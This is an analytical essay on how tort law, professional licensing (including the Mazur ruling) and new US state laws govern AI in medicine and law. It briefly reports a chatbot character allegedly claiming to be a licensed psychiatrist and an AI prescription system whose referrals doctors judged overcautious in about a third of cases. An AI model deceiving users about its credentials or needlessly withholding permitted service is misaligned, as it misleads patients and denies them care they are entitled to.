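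Judging the output by a professional standard best fits the purpose of *Woodland*, because the patient was relying on the hospital for a competent reading, whether a person or an AI produced it. It may also be the best way to make sense of the taskforce's conclusion. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a party with a non-delegable duty is likely to be liable for AI harm that it had a duty to prevent, even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI's use. If that meant liability for every wrong output, the hospital would be guaranteeing its diagnoses, which a non-delegable duty has never required. There must therefore still be a test of which mistakes are bad enough to create liability.

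### Liability for not using AI

A professional can also be negligent by not using AI. The taskforce gave three examples: a radiologist who fails to use an extremely effective, reasonably priced system for identifying cancerous tumours, an auditor who fails to use AI to look for fraud among a huge number of similar transactions, and a solicitor who fails to suggest AI-assisted review of a large set of documents. In its view, AI is a tool like any other, and a competent professional's choice of tools changes over time, as Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* explains.

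English courts judge doctors by the *Bolam* test (1957), under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did. The later case of *Bolitho* added that the opinion must withstand logical analysis. A radiologist who reads scans without AI is therefore not negligent as long as a responsible body of radiologists supports the practice and can give a logical reason for it. If the evidence for using AI becomes overwhelming, a judge could find that reason illogical, even if many radiologists still accept it.

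The patient would also have to prove that using the AI would have made a difference. That may be hard if nobody can reproduce what the system would have reported at the time. The drafters suggest that experts could fill such gaps by experiment. If the developer has kept the old version, an expert could run the old scan through it, a test that isn't possible with a radiologist who wasn't consulted.

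The same drafters expect professionals to supervise AI. A doctor who doesn't understand the tool, or who fails to oversee its outputs appropriately, also risks being found negligent. Clyde & Co concedes that liability for ignoring a tool may "sit uneasily" with human oversight when the tool is more accurate than the clinician. For now, a careful radiologist can meet both demands by using the AI and checking its output. But negligence law requires the check only because competent professionals currently think it prudent. If good evidence showed that radiologists' corrections made the results worse, it is hard to see why a court would still consider the check reasonable care. The oversight requirement is therefore not a stable criterion for reserving decisions to humans.

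### The argument that malpractice law will push doctors out

Law professors Froomkin and Kerr and computer scientist Pineau worked out where this could lead in the United States if AI became demonstrably better than doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. Malpractice law, which covers medical negligence, would then require hospitals to use it. In states where following the profession's custom is still a defence, the pressure to use AI would build only once it was in common use. Elsewhere, the pressure would come as soon as the evidence was clear, unless the AI was very expensive.

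At first doctors and AI might work best together. As the AI improved, though, a doctor who overruled it would be taking what Froomkin and colleagues call "a terrible malpractice risk", because the patient's lawyer could point to the AI's better record. Hospitals would also have a financial reason to stop employing the doctor. An AI system is an extra cost, and it saves money only if it replaces some of a radiologist's work.

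They worried about the long-term effect on medicine. AI systems at that time mostly learned to diagnose from doctors' judgments. If AI makes nearly all the diagnoses, the records available for training its successors will consist largely of its own decisions. If it regularly mistakes one disease for another and doctors treat patients accordingly, few records will show what happens to patients who get the right diagnosis, so neither the AI nor an outside observer may detect the mistake. Meanwhile, fewer doctors will train in the specialty, leaving fewer people who could catch it.

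Among other remedies, they considered letting doctors overrule AI without liability unless grossly negligent, but feared that doctors would then overrule it too often. They preferred to define the standard of care as AI plus "meaningful review by a human doctor". A doctor who overruled the AI would not automatically be in breach, but would still have to justify the decision in the ordinary way. They left the courts to decide how much review was enough, and admitted that the rule would be expensive, that some patients might be unable to afford the care, and that it would probably not be permanent.

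This would reserve a real role for humans, and for an unusual reason: the doctor need only be right sometimes when the AI is wrong, not better on average. Froomkin and colleagues point out that only those corrections would make useful new training data, and that they become rarer as the AI becomes more accurate. The benefit therefore shrinks while the cost of the doctors stays much the same. A hospital could also avoid a closed loop by following patients up and training the AI on their actual outcomes, which Froomkin and colleagues accept is possible in theory but was uncommon in 2019. They also considered paying a small corps of expert radiologists to audit the systems and create new data. That seems a more direct answer to their worry than having a doctor review every scan, though they were right that nobody knows how large the corps should be.

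### What jurors think of doctors who disagree with AI

The prediction that overruling AI will be legally dangerous depends partly on how jurors react, which researchers have begun to test. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. Bernstein concluded that missing something AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI involved, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In the brain case, mock jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the bleeding. Telling jurors how often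 the AI made mistakes also reduced the blame, according to Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

The team then varied the radiologist's routine in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* (2026). All 282 participants read about a brain scan that the AI correctly flagged as abnormal. The radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient was given a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. The share of participants who sided with the patient was 75% (106 of 142) when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's answer already available, and 53% (74 of 140) when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

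The lower figure is a little surprising, because the radiologist in the second version made the same mistake and had two chances to avoid it. Participants may have taken the first reading as evidence that the radiologist was really exercising judgment. That inference would be sensible, but the extra reading takes time, and a hospital could adopt the routine mainly to look better to future juries. Even in this version, more than half the participants sided with the patient.

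Other experiments suggest that jurors don't simply expect doctors to obey AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and whose patient then came to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on independent medical experts. They analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, who rated on a scale of 1 to 7 how reasonable the decision about a cancer patient's chemotherapy dose was.

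When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave the doctor an average of 5.45 for accepting the advice and 4.74 for rejecting it. German doctors gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting the advice got statistically equivalent ratings in all three groups. Respondents clearly penalized only the doctor who departed from both the AI and ordinary practice, and even that doctor's average rating was above the middle of the scale. If AI outperforms doctors by recommending things that most of them would not, these results give only limited support to the prediction that doctors will be afraid to overrule it. However, the answers date from 2023 and 2024, and people who have since got used to better AI may be less forgiving.

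These participants all judged short written cases alone, without hearing lawyers or deliberating with others, and English judges decide clinical negligence cases without a jury. But real courts also see an unrepresentative set of disagreements between doctors and AI. A radiologist who correctly ignores an AI's false alarm spares the patient needless treatment, and nobody sues. Lawsuits come from cases where the patient was harmed, so a doctor thinking about liability has some reason to defer to the AI even when their own judgment is good.

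The hospital's managers can therefore expect tort law to give an injured patient someone to sue, but it will not specify which decisions a doctor must make. If competent hospitals come to let AI read scans alone, negligence law will not stop this hospital from doing the same, though the hospital may have to pay when the AI makes a bad mistake. If the managers keep the scans for radiologists working unaided, it will be no defence that a human decided, and a patient whose tumour was missed may sue them for not using AI.

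## How licensing decides who may perform which acts

Licensing law, unlike tort law, settles who may do the work before anyone gets hurt, usually by making it a crime for anybody else.

New York's medical licensing law is fairly typical of American ones. It defines the practice of medicine broadly, to include diagnosing, operating on or prescribing for almost any physical complaint. Only a licensed person may do these things or use the title "physician". The restriction on the title stops people from passing themselves off as doctors, while the restriction on the acts goes further and stops them from treating even patients who know they have no licence.

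British law relies more on protected titles. An unregistered person may generally diagnose illnesses for money, so long as they don't pretend to be a registered doctor. Parliament has reserved some particular acts, such as practising dentistry and, except in emergencies, attending a woman in childbirth. Anybody in England may call themselves a lawyer and sell legal advice, but only a qualified solicitor may use the title "solicitor". A protected title gives customers some information and leaves the choice to them. Such a title would do little to restrict the hospital's AI system, which no patient is likely to mistake for a registered doctor, so only a rule about acts could keep decisions with people.

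How much such a rule covers depends on how it defines the act. Ontario reserves fourteen "controlled acts" to health professionals, rather than medicine as a whole. One of them is telling a patient that a particular disease is causing their symptoms, when the patient is likely to rely on it. Working out the diagnosis is not on the list. This rule alone would apparently not stop a Toronto hospital from having software read a scan and a doctor give the patient the result. A New York hospital that did the same would have to argue that the software was not making a diagnosis.

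A licence usually requires a degree, supervised experience, a passed examination and a clean record. These requirements are only rough evidence of skill at any particular task. An American medical licence generally covers all of medicine, so licensing law alone would let a dermatologist perform brain surgery. Hospitals, insurers and the fear of lawsuits prevent this. Other health professions have a narrower scope of practice, which is the set of acts their licence permits. In more than half of American states, nurse practitioners, who are nurses with postgraduate training, may diagnose and prescribe independently. In the other states, they need a physician's supervision or an agreement with a physician. A nurse practitioner who moves to another state can therefore lose the right to prescribe independently, even though their competence has not changed.

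Most licensing regimes also have exemptions, and some are hard to explain by competence. In England, a party to a lawsuit may conduct it without any legal training. Only authorised people may prepare a deed that transfers land, but the law exempts an individual who does the work unpaid, whatever their skill at drafting.

A regulator can fine, suspend or expel the people it has licensed. It can also punish them for failing to supervise somebody else.

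### The engineer's seal

American states let unlicensed staff do much of the work on an engineering design, but a licensed engineer must seal the final plans. The engineer may seal only work of which they have been in "responsible charge". Under Florida's rule, this means the engineer must be able to answer questions from an equally qualified engineer about decisions made during the project, such as the choice of materials or the method of analysis. The answers must show that the engineer made those decisions and knew enough about the project to make them, though the engineer need not win an argument about them. Someone who first sees the drawings on the day they seal them would normally fail this test.

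The best-known disciplinary case followed the collapse of two suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in 1981, which killed 114 people. The engineers had planned to hang both walkways from the same steel rods. The steel fabricator replaced these with two sets of rods, so the lower walkway hung from the upper one. This roughly doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections, and nobody at the engineering firm calculated whether they could bear it. Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, and of Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings. Gillum argued that he should not lose his licence for Duncan's failures. In 1988 a Missouri appeals court disagreed, because an engineer who seals plans takes personal responsibility for them.

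Gillum's case shows that a seal can make someone responsible for decisions they never examined. Florida's test is more useful for keeping decisions with humans because it can check that the engineer did more than sign. The test is also fairly stable as AI improves. Even if an AI system designed better connections than the engineer could, the engineer would still have to explain the design before sealing it. The state might then decide that this requirement was too expensive, but the AI's greater skill would not change what the test requires.

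### Six reserved activities and their history

The Legal Services Act 2007, which covers England and Wales, has a list of six "reserved legal activities". The Legal Services Board (LSB) oversees the profession's regulators, and the LSB's *Reserved legal activities* sets out what they are:

- exercising a right of audience, which means appearing before a court and questioning witnesses
- conducting litigation, which means starting, pursuing or defending court proceedings and taking the formal steps that go with them
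- "reserved instrument activities", mostly the preparation of documents about land
- preparing the papers needed to obtain or oppose a grant of probate, which gives someone authority to deal with a dead person's estate
- notarial activities, such as authenticating documents for use abroad
- administering oaths

Carrying on one of these activities without authorisation or an exemption is an offence, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. A person has a defence if they didn't know, and couldn't reasonably have known, that they were committing the offence.

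The list of reserved legal activities has surprising omissions. Anyone may advise a client to abandon a strong claim, even though only an authorised person may take responsibility for issuing a claim. Anyone may also write a client's will, although a mistake in it may be discovered only after the client has died and can no longer correct it.

Stephen Mayson, who directed a research institute on legal services, searched the history of the six activities for criteria for reserving others, but found little guidance. He called their origins "remarkably obscure" and saw little sign of a common policy behind them, according to Legal Futures' *LSB "unwise" to change reserved activities without proper criteria, warns Mayson*. The conveyancing monopoly, for example, dates from 1804, when the prime minister, Pitt the Younger, wanted to appease lawyers unhappy about a tax increase. New Law Journal reported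 that the institute also found evidence that some of the reservations were meant to protect the legal profession. By 2017, in a passage that Stephen Nelson quotes, Mayson was calling the six activities "historical anachronisms that often emerged from political bartering and expedience".

Mayson and Olivia Marley then asked which reservations the public interest could justify and, to his surprise, proposed more of them rather than abolition of the list, according to Legal Futures' *Mayson*. New Law Journal's *Reform justified, regulatory review finds* (2019) reported that, in a later review, he found a stronger case for reserving advocacy and litigation than for reserving probate. Testing reservations against the public interest seems the right way to treat a rule with a disreputable past. Pitt's motives don't show that house buyers would be safe without the monopoly, but they do make its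 long survival poor evidence that buyers need it. The list names six activities but gives no criteria for deciding what to reserve to humans.

### *Mazur*: doing the work and carrying it on

Judges still have to apply the list, and Sir Geoffrey Vos said at the *Mazur* appeal that the legislation was difficult "because it's historical", according to Kingsley Napley (2026). Sir Colin Birss (2026) set out the facts for the Court of Appeal in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives*. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys said that two clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, owed it more than £50,000 on an unpaid bill, and it hired a second firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to sue them. Peter Middleton, Goldsmith Bowers' head of commercial litigation, drafted the claim and submitted it through the court's website.

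Middleton had no practising certificate. He had been a solicitor until his suspension in 2008, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) had since allowed Goldsmith Bowers to employ him under supervision. His supervisor, the solicitor Robert Ashall, discussed cases with him regularly and met him every month. Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves throughout, noticed that Middleton had no certificate and argued that he was conducting litigation illegally. In December 2024 the SRA said he had done nothing wrong, because a regulated firm's employees could carry out reserved activities. The SRA had abandoned that view by the time the dispute reached the High Court.

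On 16 September 2025 Mr Justice Sheldon held that an unauthorised employee may support a solicitor who is conducting litigation, but may not conduct it, even under a solicitor's supervision. He did not decide whether Middleton had been supporting or conducting the litigation.

Many firms had worked on the opposite assumption for decades. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX) regulates about 17,500 lawyers, most of whom are not individually authorised to conduct litigation. Law centres, charities that give free legal help, may have one solicitor for every five caseworkers. In *XX v GH (Legal Services Act 2007 Exemption), Re*, Judge Farquhar recorded that one family law firm had asked a judge to exempt a chartered legal executive so that she could conduct its cases. CILEX had taken no part in *Mazur*, but it obtained permission to appeal.

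The Court of Appeal allowed the appeal on 31 March 2026. Birss, who gave the main judgment, separated two phrases that Sheldon had treated together. The "conduct of litigation" means tasks such as issuing a claim or serving a document. To "carry on" the conduct of litigation is to direct and control those tasks and be responsible for them. It is an offence to carry on the conduct of litigation without authorisation. A clerk who issues a claim on a solicitor's behalf performs one of these tasks, but the solicitor carries on the conduct of litigation, so the clerk commits no offence.

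Much of Birss's reasoning was historical. In *Law Society v Waterlow* (1883) the House of Lords allowed law stationers to take wills to the probate registry for solicitors, because a solicitor was responsible for each application. In *Myers v Elman* (1940) a solicitor who was away from his office for weeks at a time tried to avoid a costs order by blaming his experienced but unqualified managing clerk, and lost. Lord Atkin said that the machinery of justice would not work without such clerks, and that it made no difference to the court or the other side who had done the work. Birss saw no sign that Parliament had meant to end this practice in 2007.

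A concession by the other side also helped CILEX. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, first argued that a solicitor must approve every claim before it goes out. The SRA then accepted that, in simple debt cases, staff could issue a claim no solicitor knew about, provided there were rigorous controls and detailed flow charts. The Law Society adopted this position. CILEX reasonably replied that if a clerk may issue a claim no solicitor has seen, the offence can't consist simply of issuing it.

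The wording of the Act better supported Sheldon's view. The Act expressly allows unauthorised staff to prepare deeds and probate papers under supervision but has no such exemption for litigation, and the LSB said this omission settled the matter. Birss answered that each activity has its own history, so the drafting for one is not a safe guide to another. That is not wholly convincing, since on his reading of "carry on", a supervised clerk who prepares a deed might not need an exemption either. But rejecting his reading would have meant holding that Parliament had criminalised a practice on which the courts depended without mentioning it.

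The solicitor must keep real control as well as formal responsibility. In some cases this means approving each step in advance, but in routine ones regular meetings and checks on a sample of the work may be enough. CILEX accepted that a solicitor on a year's sabbatical could not be carrying on the firm's litigation, though one on a week's holiday could. Litigants who represent themselves, by contrast, cannot delegate the conduct of their case, because their right to conduct it is personal. Anybody who helps them may do mechanical tasks, as a postal worker does in delivering a claim form, but commits an offence by taking responsibility for the formal steps.

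Lady Justice Andrews agreed with Birss but cautioned that the question in every case is whether the unauthorised person is "in truth" acting on behalf of the authorised one. If not, the unauthorised person commits an offence, presumably regardless of whose name is on the file.

RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026) reports that the court left the details of supervision to the regulators, whose earlier guidance the LSB found inconsistent. The SRA may take action if an unauthorised person decides the strategy of a case or makes the substantive decisions in it, according to its *Effective supervision*, revised in June 2026. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* describes an example of ineffective supervision, in which a solicitor with their own caseload looks at the work of ten paralegals every few months.

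In another of the SRA's examples, a solicitor who qualified three years ago asks how to supervise an unauthorised colleague with 20 years' experience. The SRA replies that the solicitor is responsible for the colleague's work and cannot delegate that responsibility. The solicitor should consider whether they are able to do the job, but the SRA thinks the arrangement can work with clear roles and proper systems. English regulation therefore already accepts that a supervisor may know less than the person they supervise, as a solicitor overseeing a very capable AI system would.

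### Whether the reasoning covers software

The judgment does not mention AI. The Act makes it an offence for a "person" to carry on a reserved activity without authorisation. Garfield AI is a law firm whose software helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. Before the appeal, its founder, Philip Young, argued that the software is not a person and so cannot conduct litigation, according to Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*. He added that a qualified solicitor checks each document before it goes out.

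Software can't commit the offence because it isn't a "person", but somebody still chooses to run it and let it issue claims. If no authorised individual controls that process, a court could well decide that the company behind the software is carrying on litigation illegally. Having a solicitor check Garfield's documents is therefore a better defence than arguing that software isn't a "person".

Birss's distinction ought to help firms like Garfield. If carrying on litigation means directing it and being responsible for it, it should not matter much whether a clerk or a program performs the individual tasks. The program may even be the easier case, because it cannot take over legal responsibility from the solicitor as a clerk might. But a court would have grounds to treat software differently, because Birss relied on more than a century of delegation to human clerks, and because the regulators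 can make rules for a firm's employees.

While the appeal was pending, the Law Society said it was "unresolved" whether AI could lawfully make key decisions that would amount to conducting litigation if a person made them, according to Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur*. The SRA's June guidance partly answers this by requiring that an authorised individual keep ultimate responsibility for legal services delivered with AI and that the AI's output receive "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement". It doesn't settle whether checking a sample, which Birss allowed for routine work by clerks, would also be enough for software. In August 2026 the SRA followed the guidance with a warning notice, *Misuse of AI*. It had received 42 reports of possible misuse in a year, New Law Journal reported, and its concerns included invented legal citations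 and the disclosure of clients' confidential information.

Garfield has won its first trial. According to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*, the software prepared and issued the claim, responded to the defence and counterclaim, and drafted four witness statements. A junior barrister argued the case in court. The barrister therefore exercised the right of audience, which is a reserved activity, while the software did much of the work of a second reserved activity, conducting the litigation.

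Akber Datoo, a Law Society council member who runs a legal technology company, worries that a solicitor in this position could become a fuse, a part that controls nothing and exists to fail when the system is under strain. He asks whether the solicitor is conducting the litigation at all if the software selects the next step, writes the document and files it, and the solicitor's review is nominal. This is close to Andrews's question about what is happening "in truth". Florida's test for engineers would be a fair way to find out. Another solicitor could ask the supervising solicitor why the claim relies on one clause of the contract and not another, and see whether they know.

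### The economic arguments

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic defence of medical licensing in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963). Patients know far less than doctors. They can't easily judge a treatment before they buy it, and often can't afterwards either, because people recover or die for many reasons. Strict entry requirements for doctors give patients some assurance that they can't get from experience. Arrow also saw that if the law keeps everyone else out of every part of medicine, doctors will spend expensive time on tasks that need only a fraction of their training.

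A 2025 television programme illustrated his point about judging quality. Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepared the documents for a builder's £4,500 claim. The builder, who could compare the prices but not the quality of the legal work, preferred Garfield, which cost £120 with tax instead of £1,080. The trainee's supervisor, a lawyer who didn't know who had written which documents, preferred the trainee's because they contained more information.

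Hayne Leland, in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), worked out mathematically when a minimum standard improves such a market. In a simplified example with invented numbers, three lawyers can each do one job.

| Lawyer | Lowest fee the lawyer will accept | What the work is worth to a client |
|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | £150 |
| B | £210 | £250 |
| C | £290 | £350 |

Each job is worth more to the client than the lowest fee the lawyer would accept. But clients who can't tell the lawyers apart will pay no more than the average value of the work, £250. C won't work for that and leaves. The average falls to £200, so B leaves too, and only A's poor work remains on sale. The total gain, meaning the value of the work minus the lowest acceptable fee, is £50. If a licensing rule excludes A, the average rises to £300, B and C both stay, and the total gain is £100, with £40 from B's work and £60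 from C's.

If clients could see the quality for themselves, all three jobs would go ahead and the total gain would be £150. Licensing is therefore better here than leaving clients uninformed, but giving them good information would be better still. If C wrote the standard, C would have an incentive to set it high enough to exclude B, because C could then charge up to £350, while the total gain would fall to £60. Leland warned that a profession in charge of its own standard may set it too high.

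Arrow's and Leland's reasoning supports reserving acts to suppliers who are good enough, whether or not they are human. Until recently, every such supplier was a person. But a rule that excluded work worth less than £250 would admit any AI system that met the standard.

Milton Friedman, in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), thought that even doctors should not need a licence. A certificate could show patients which examinations a doctor had passed, and patients could decide whether that was worth paying for. He noticed that an occupation's own members usually ask legislatures to license it, and its customers seldom do. In the early 1950s about 5% of American workers needed a state licence. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger, in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013), put the share at 29%, and found that licensed workers earned about 18% more than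 comparable unlicensed ones. Higher pay gives licensed workers a reason to defend licensing, but it does not prove that licensing is a racket, since the two groups may differ in ways the survey missed.

Professions also control many of the boards that apply the rules. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. Most of the complaints that prompted the letters were about the non-dentists' low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that such a board can be liable under competition law unless the state actively supervises it.

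Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, found that about 85% of American licensing boards must by law have a majority from the profession they regulate. She later spent several years attending board meetings for *The Licensing Racket* (2025). In her account, boards are strict with newcomers and outsiders but forgiving towards established members, including doctors who had prescribed opioids recklessly or sexually abused patients. A common argument for keeping decisions with licensed people is that they, unlike machines, can lose their licence. Her account weakens this argument, because the threat has little force if boards rarely carry it out.

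Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend its experiment with automated prescription renewals. Most of the board's members are physicians, who know more about prescribing than most people but were also judging a system that competes with them.

### Whether licensing improves quality

Some of the best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from the early twentieth century, when many American midwives had no formal training. States and cities began to require licences at different times between 1900 and 1940, so Mark Anderson and colleagues could compare changes in death rates in places that had adopted a requirement with changes in places that had not (*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, 2020). Licensing midwives reduced deaths among mothers by about 7%. The effect on infant deaths was smaller and less certain. This is good support for Arrow, but it concerns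 the introduction of a basic standard where there had been none, so it provides little evidence about the effect of adding another year to the training of people who are already competent.

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), by Chiara Farronato and colleagues, uses data from a large American website where householders hire plumbers, electricians and other tradespeople. The site displayed a tradesperson's licence only after verifying it, so the researchers could compare customers' choices before and after the licence appeared. Those choices changed little when it did, but prices and other customers' reviews mattered a good deal. Across states and trades, stricter licensing was associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with better reviews or more customers returning to the site.

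Online reviews supply some of the information that clients in Leland's model lack, which may be why the licence added so little. But a customer who sees that the lights work can't tell whether the wiring will start a fire in ten years, so satisfaction is a poor measure of the dangers that licensing is supposed to prevent.

Expert assessment avoids that problem. In a small study of English will-writing, researchers posed as ordinary clients, or worked with them, to obtain 101 wills for experts to assess. About a quarter of the solicitors' wills were poor, as were about a quarter of those by will-writers who need no licence, according to Legal Futures' *Don’t exploit clients’ lack of knowledge about wills, SRA tells solicitors*. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the solicitors' longer training did not produce an obvious advantage.

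Training made more difference in American emergency departments. In the winter of 2016–17, the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for military veterans, began to let nurse practitioners treat patients without a physician's supervision. *The Productivity of Professions* (2022), by David Chan and Yiqun Chen, examined the results at 44 of the agency's emergency departments. Because nurse practitioners may get easier patients, Chan and Chen compared patients by how many nurse practitioners were on duty when each patient arrived. That number affects who treats a patient but should be unrelated to how ill the patient is.

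Patients treated by nurse practitioners stayed in the department 11% longer than those treated by physicians, and their care there cost about 7% more. Their rate of preventable hospital admissions over the next 30 days was 20% higher. The extra costs outweighed the savings from nurse practitioners' lower pay, and the gap was wider for complicated cases. This gives hospitals a reason to prefer physicians for those cases.

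But the differences within each profession were larger than the difference between them. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would outperform a randomly chosen physician 38% of the time. A rule that reserves emergency care to physicians would therefore misjudge many individuals, even though it would be right on average. A hospital that could measure each clinician's results would do better to assign patients by those results than by licence, and it could judge an AI system the same way.

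## Laws that bar, supervise or license AI in professional work

*States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that American state legislators introduced more than 280 AI bills affecting health care in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July. Some recent laws bar AI from a profession, while others allow it if a licensed person supervises. Utah suspends its licensing rules for companies that accept certain conditions, and a policy group in Texas wants states to license AI companies as health care providers.

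### Bans on AI therapists

Nevada and Illinois restricted AI therapy in 2025. Nevada's AB 406 bars companies from offering an AI system that provides what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it, or from claiming that a system can provide such care. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work. The Illinois law is more detailed about what therapists may delegate to AI. AI may help with notes and scheduling, but it may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with a client, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts.

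The Illinois legislature said it wanted to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. That reason concerns competence, but the ban has no exception for a system that proves competent. If good trials showed that a chatbot treated depression as well as the average therapist, the ban would remain in force, but its stated reason would no longer support it. The legislature would then have to repeal the ban or find a better reason for it.

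Competence doesn't fully explain Illinois's therapy law even now. The law exempts religious counselling and peer support, whose providers need no training in therapy, and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. A company might try to use the self-help exemption by calling its chatbot a wellness companion, although users may tell it the same things they would have told a therapist.

Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI for the unlicensed practice of medicine, alleging that one of its chatbot characters presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. A chatbot can easily deceive people in this way, though a hospital's scan-reading system is unlikely to. Falsely claiming to hold a licence is wrong however good the advice is, so this reason for acting against AI does not weaken as AI improves. But it reserves very little work to humans, because the company could comply by making its characters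 admit that they are software, unless a court decides that the conversations themselves amounted to practising medicine.

### Laws that require a licensed person

Texas's SB 1188, also from 2025, lets doctors and other practitioners use AI to help diagnose patients and choose treatments. They must stay within the scope of their licence, tell patients about the AI and review the records it produces, following the state medical board's standards for medical records. The law relies on both competence and responsibility, since a qualified person is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes and the board can discipline that person for failing to. But the duty to review records is hard to enforce unless somebody defines what counts as a review, because a doctor who only opens and closes each record could claim to have complied.

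In Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), the physician Azra Bihorac discusses four AI bills that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had to decide on in September 2026. He signed two of them. AB 1979 bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves to licensed clinicians, and requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when software advises them. SB 503 requires developers and users of AI to look for certain risks of bias and reduce them, a duty that doesn't concern who makes the final decision.

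AB 1979 bars AI from performing functions that California already reserves to licensed people, and it adds no new reason for reserving them. If California stopped reserving a function, the bar on AI performing it would disappear too.

The two bills that Newsom vetoed tried to specify what a clinician's judgment requires in practice. Under SB 903, an AI could have scored a mental health questionnaire, but a licensed professional would have had to interpret the result. Newsom objected that the restrictions were too broad and would make professionals directly approve even routine screening results. He invited legislators to try again with a narrower bill.

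AB 2575 would have protected clinicians from retaliation when they overruled an AI. Newsom objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to settle questions about clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. This is a reasonable objection to who would hear the cases, but another body, such as the nursing board, could have judged the clinical questions. Without protection from retaliation, a nurse may have the legal right to disagree with the hospital's software under AB 1979, which Newsom signed, and still expect to lose shifts for exercising that right. She therefore has less power to change the AI's output than AB 1979 suggests.

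### Utah's experiment with prescription renewals

Utah has gone further than most states in planning for AI to act without a clinician. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, doctors review each prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review each renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they check only 5–10% of renewals each month.

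A patient pays $4, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The AI checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in the patient's health. It refers complicated cases to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can also ask for one.

Progress has been slow. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) cites company data obtained by journalists showing that Doctronic received 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Tanner noted that in early November a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. Nonalgorithmic says the first 250 reviews apply separately to each group of medicines, which may explain the delay. Ten months after the launch, the state therefore had no evidence of how the AI performs when nobody checks a renewal before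 it goes out.

The results from the first five months are encouraging. Reviewing doctors accepted 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. A second doctor then looked at the questioned cases and usually thought the extra information unnecessary. The company has publicised a higher figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it, as Fierce Healthcare explains. But the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned. A second doctor reviewing the other 91% would probably have questioned a few of those, so the figure could have gone down as well as up.

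Doctronic's AI referred 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors thought 31% of those referrals were overcautious. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy welcomed this caution in a new system, though Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. According to the office's slides for the licensing board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. About three months in, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits.

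For Legion, another company in Utah's programme, doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% would have failed. Such a test works well while the goal is for the AI to match doctors, but it could hold back an AI that had become better than them. An AI that disagreed with its reviewers in 2% of cases, and was right each time, would still fail the 99% test unless it persuaded them.

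### The dispute between the board and the AI office

In a letter of 20 April 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) requested that the pilot be suspended. It warned that without a reassessment at each refill, patients might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live.

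The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Its officials pointed out that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that practising clinicians had vetted the plan before launch, and that the board's role was only advisory. The point about review was true but did not address the board's concern about a plan to stop reviewing each renewal in advance. The officials confirmed that this was still the plan.

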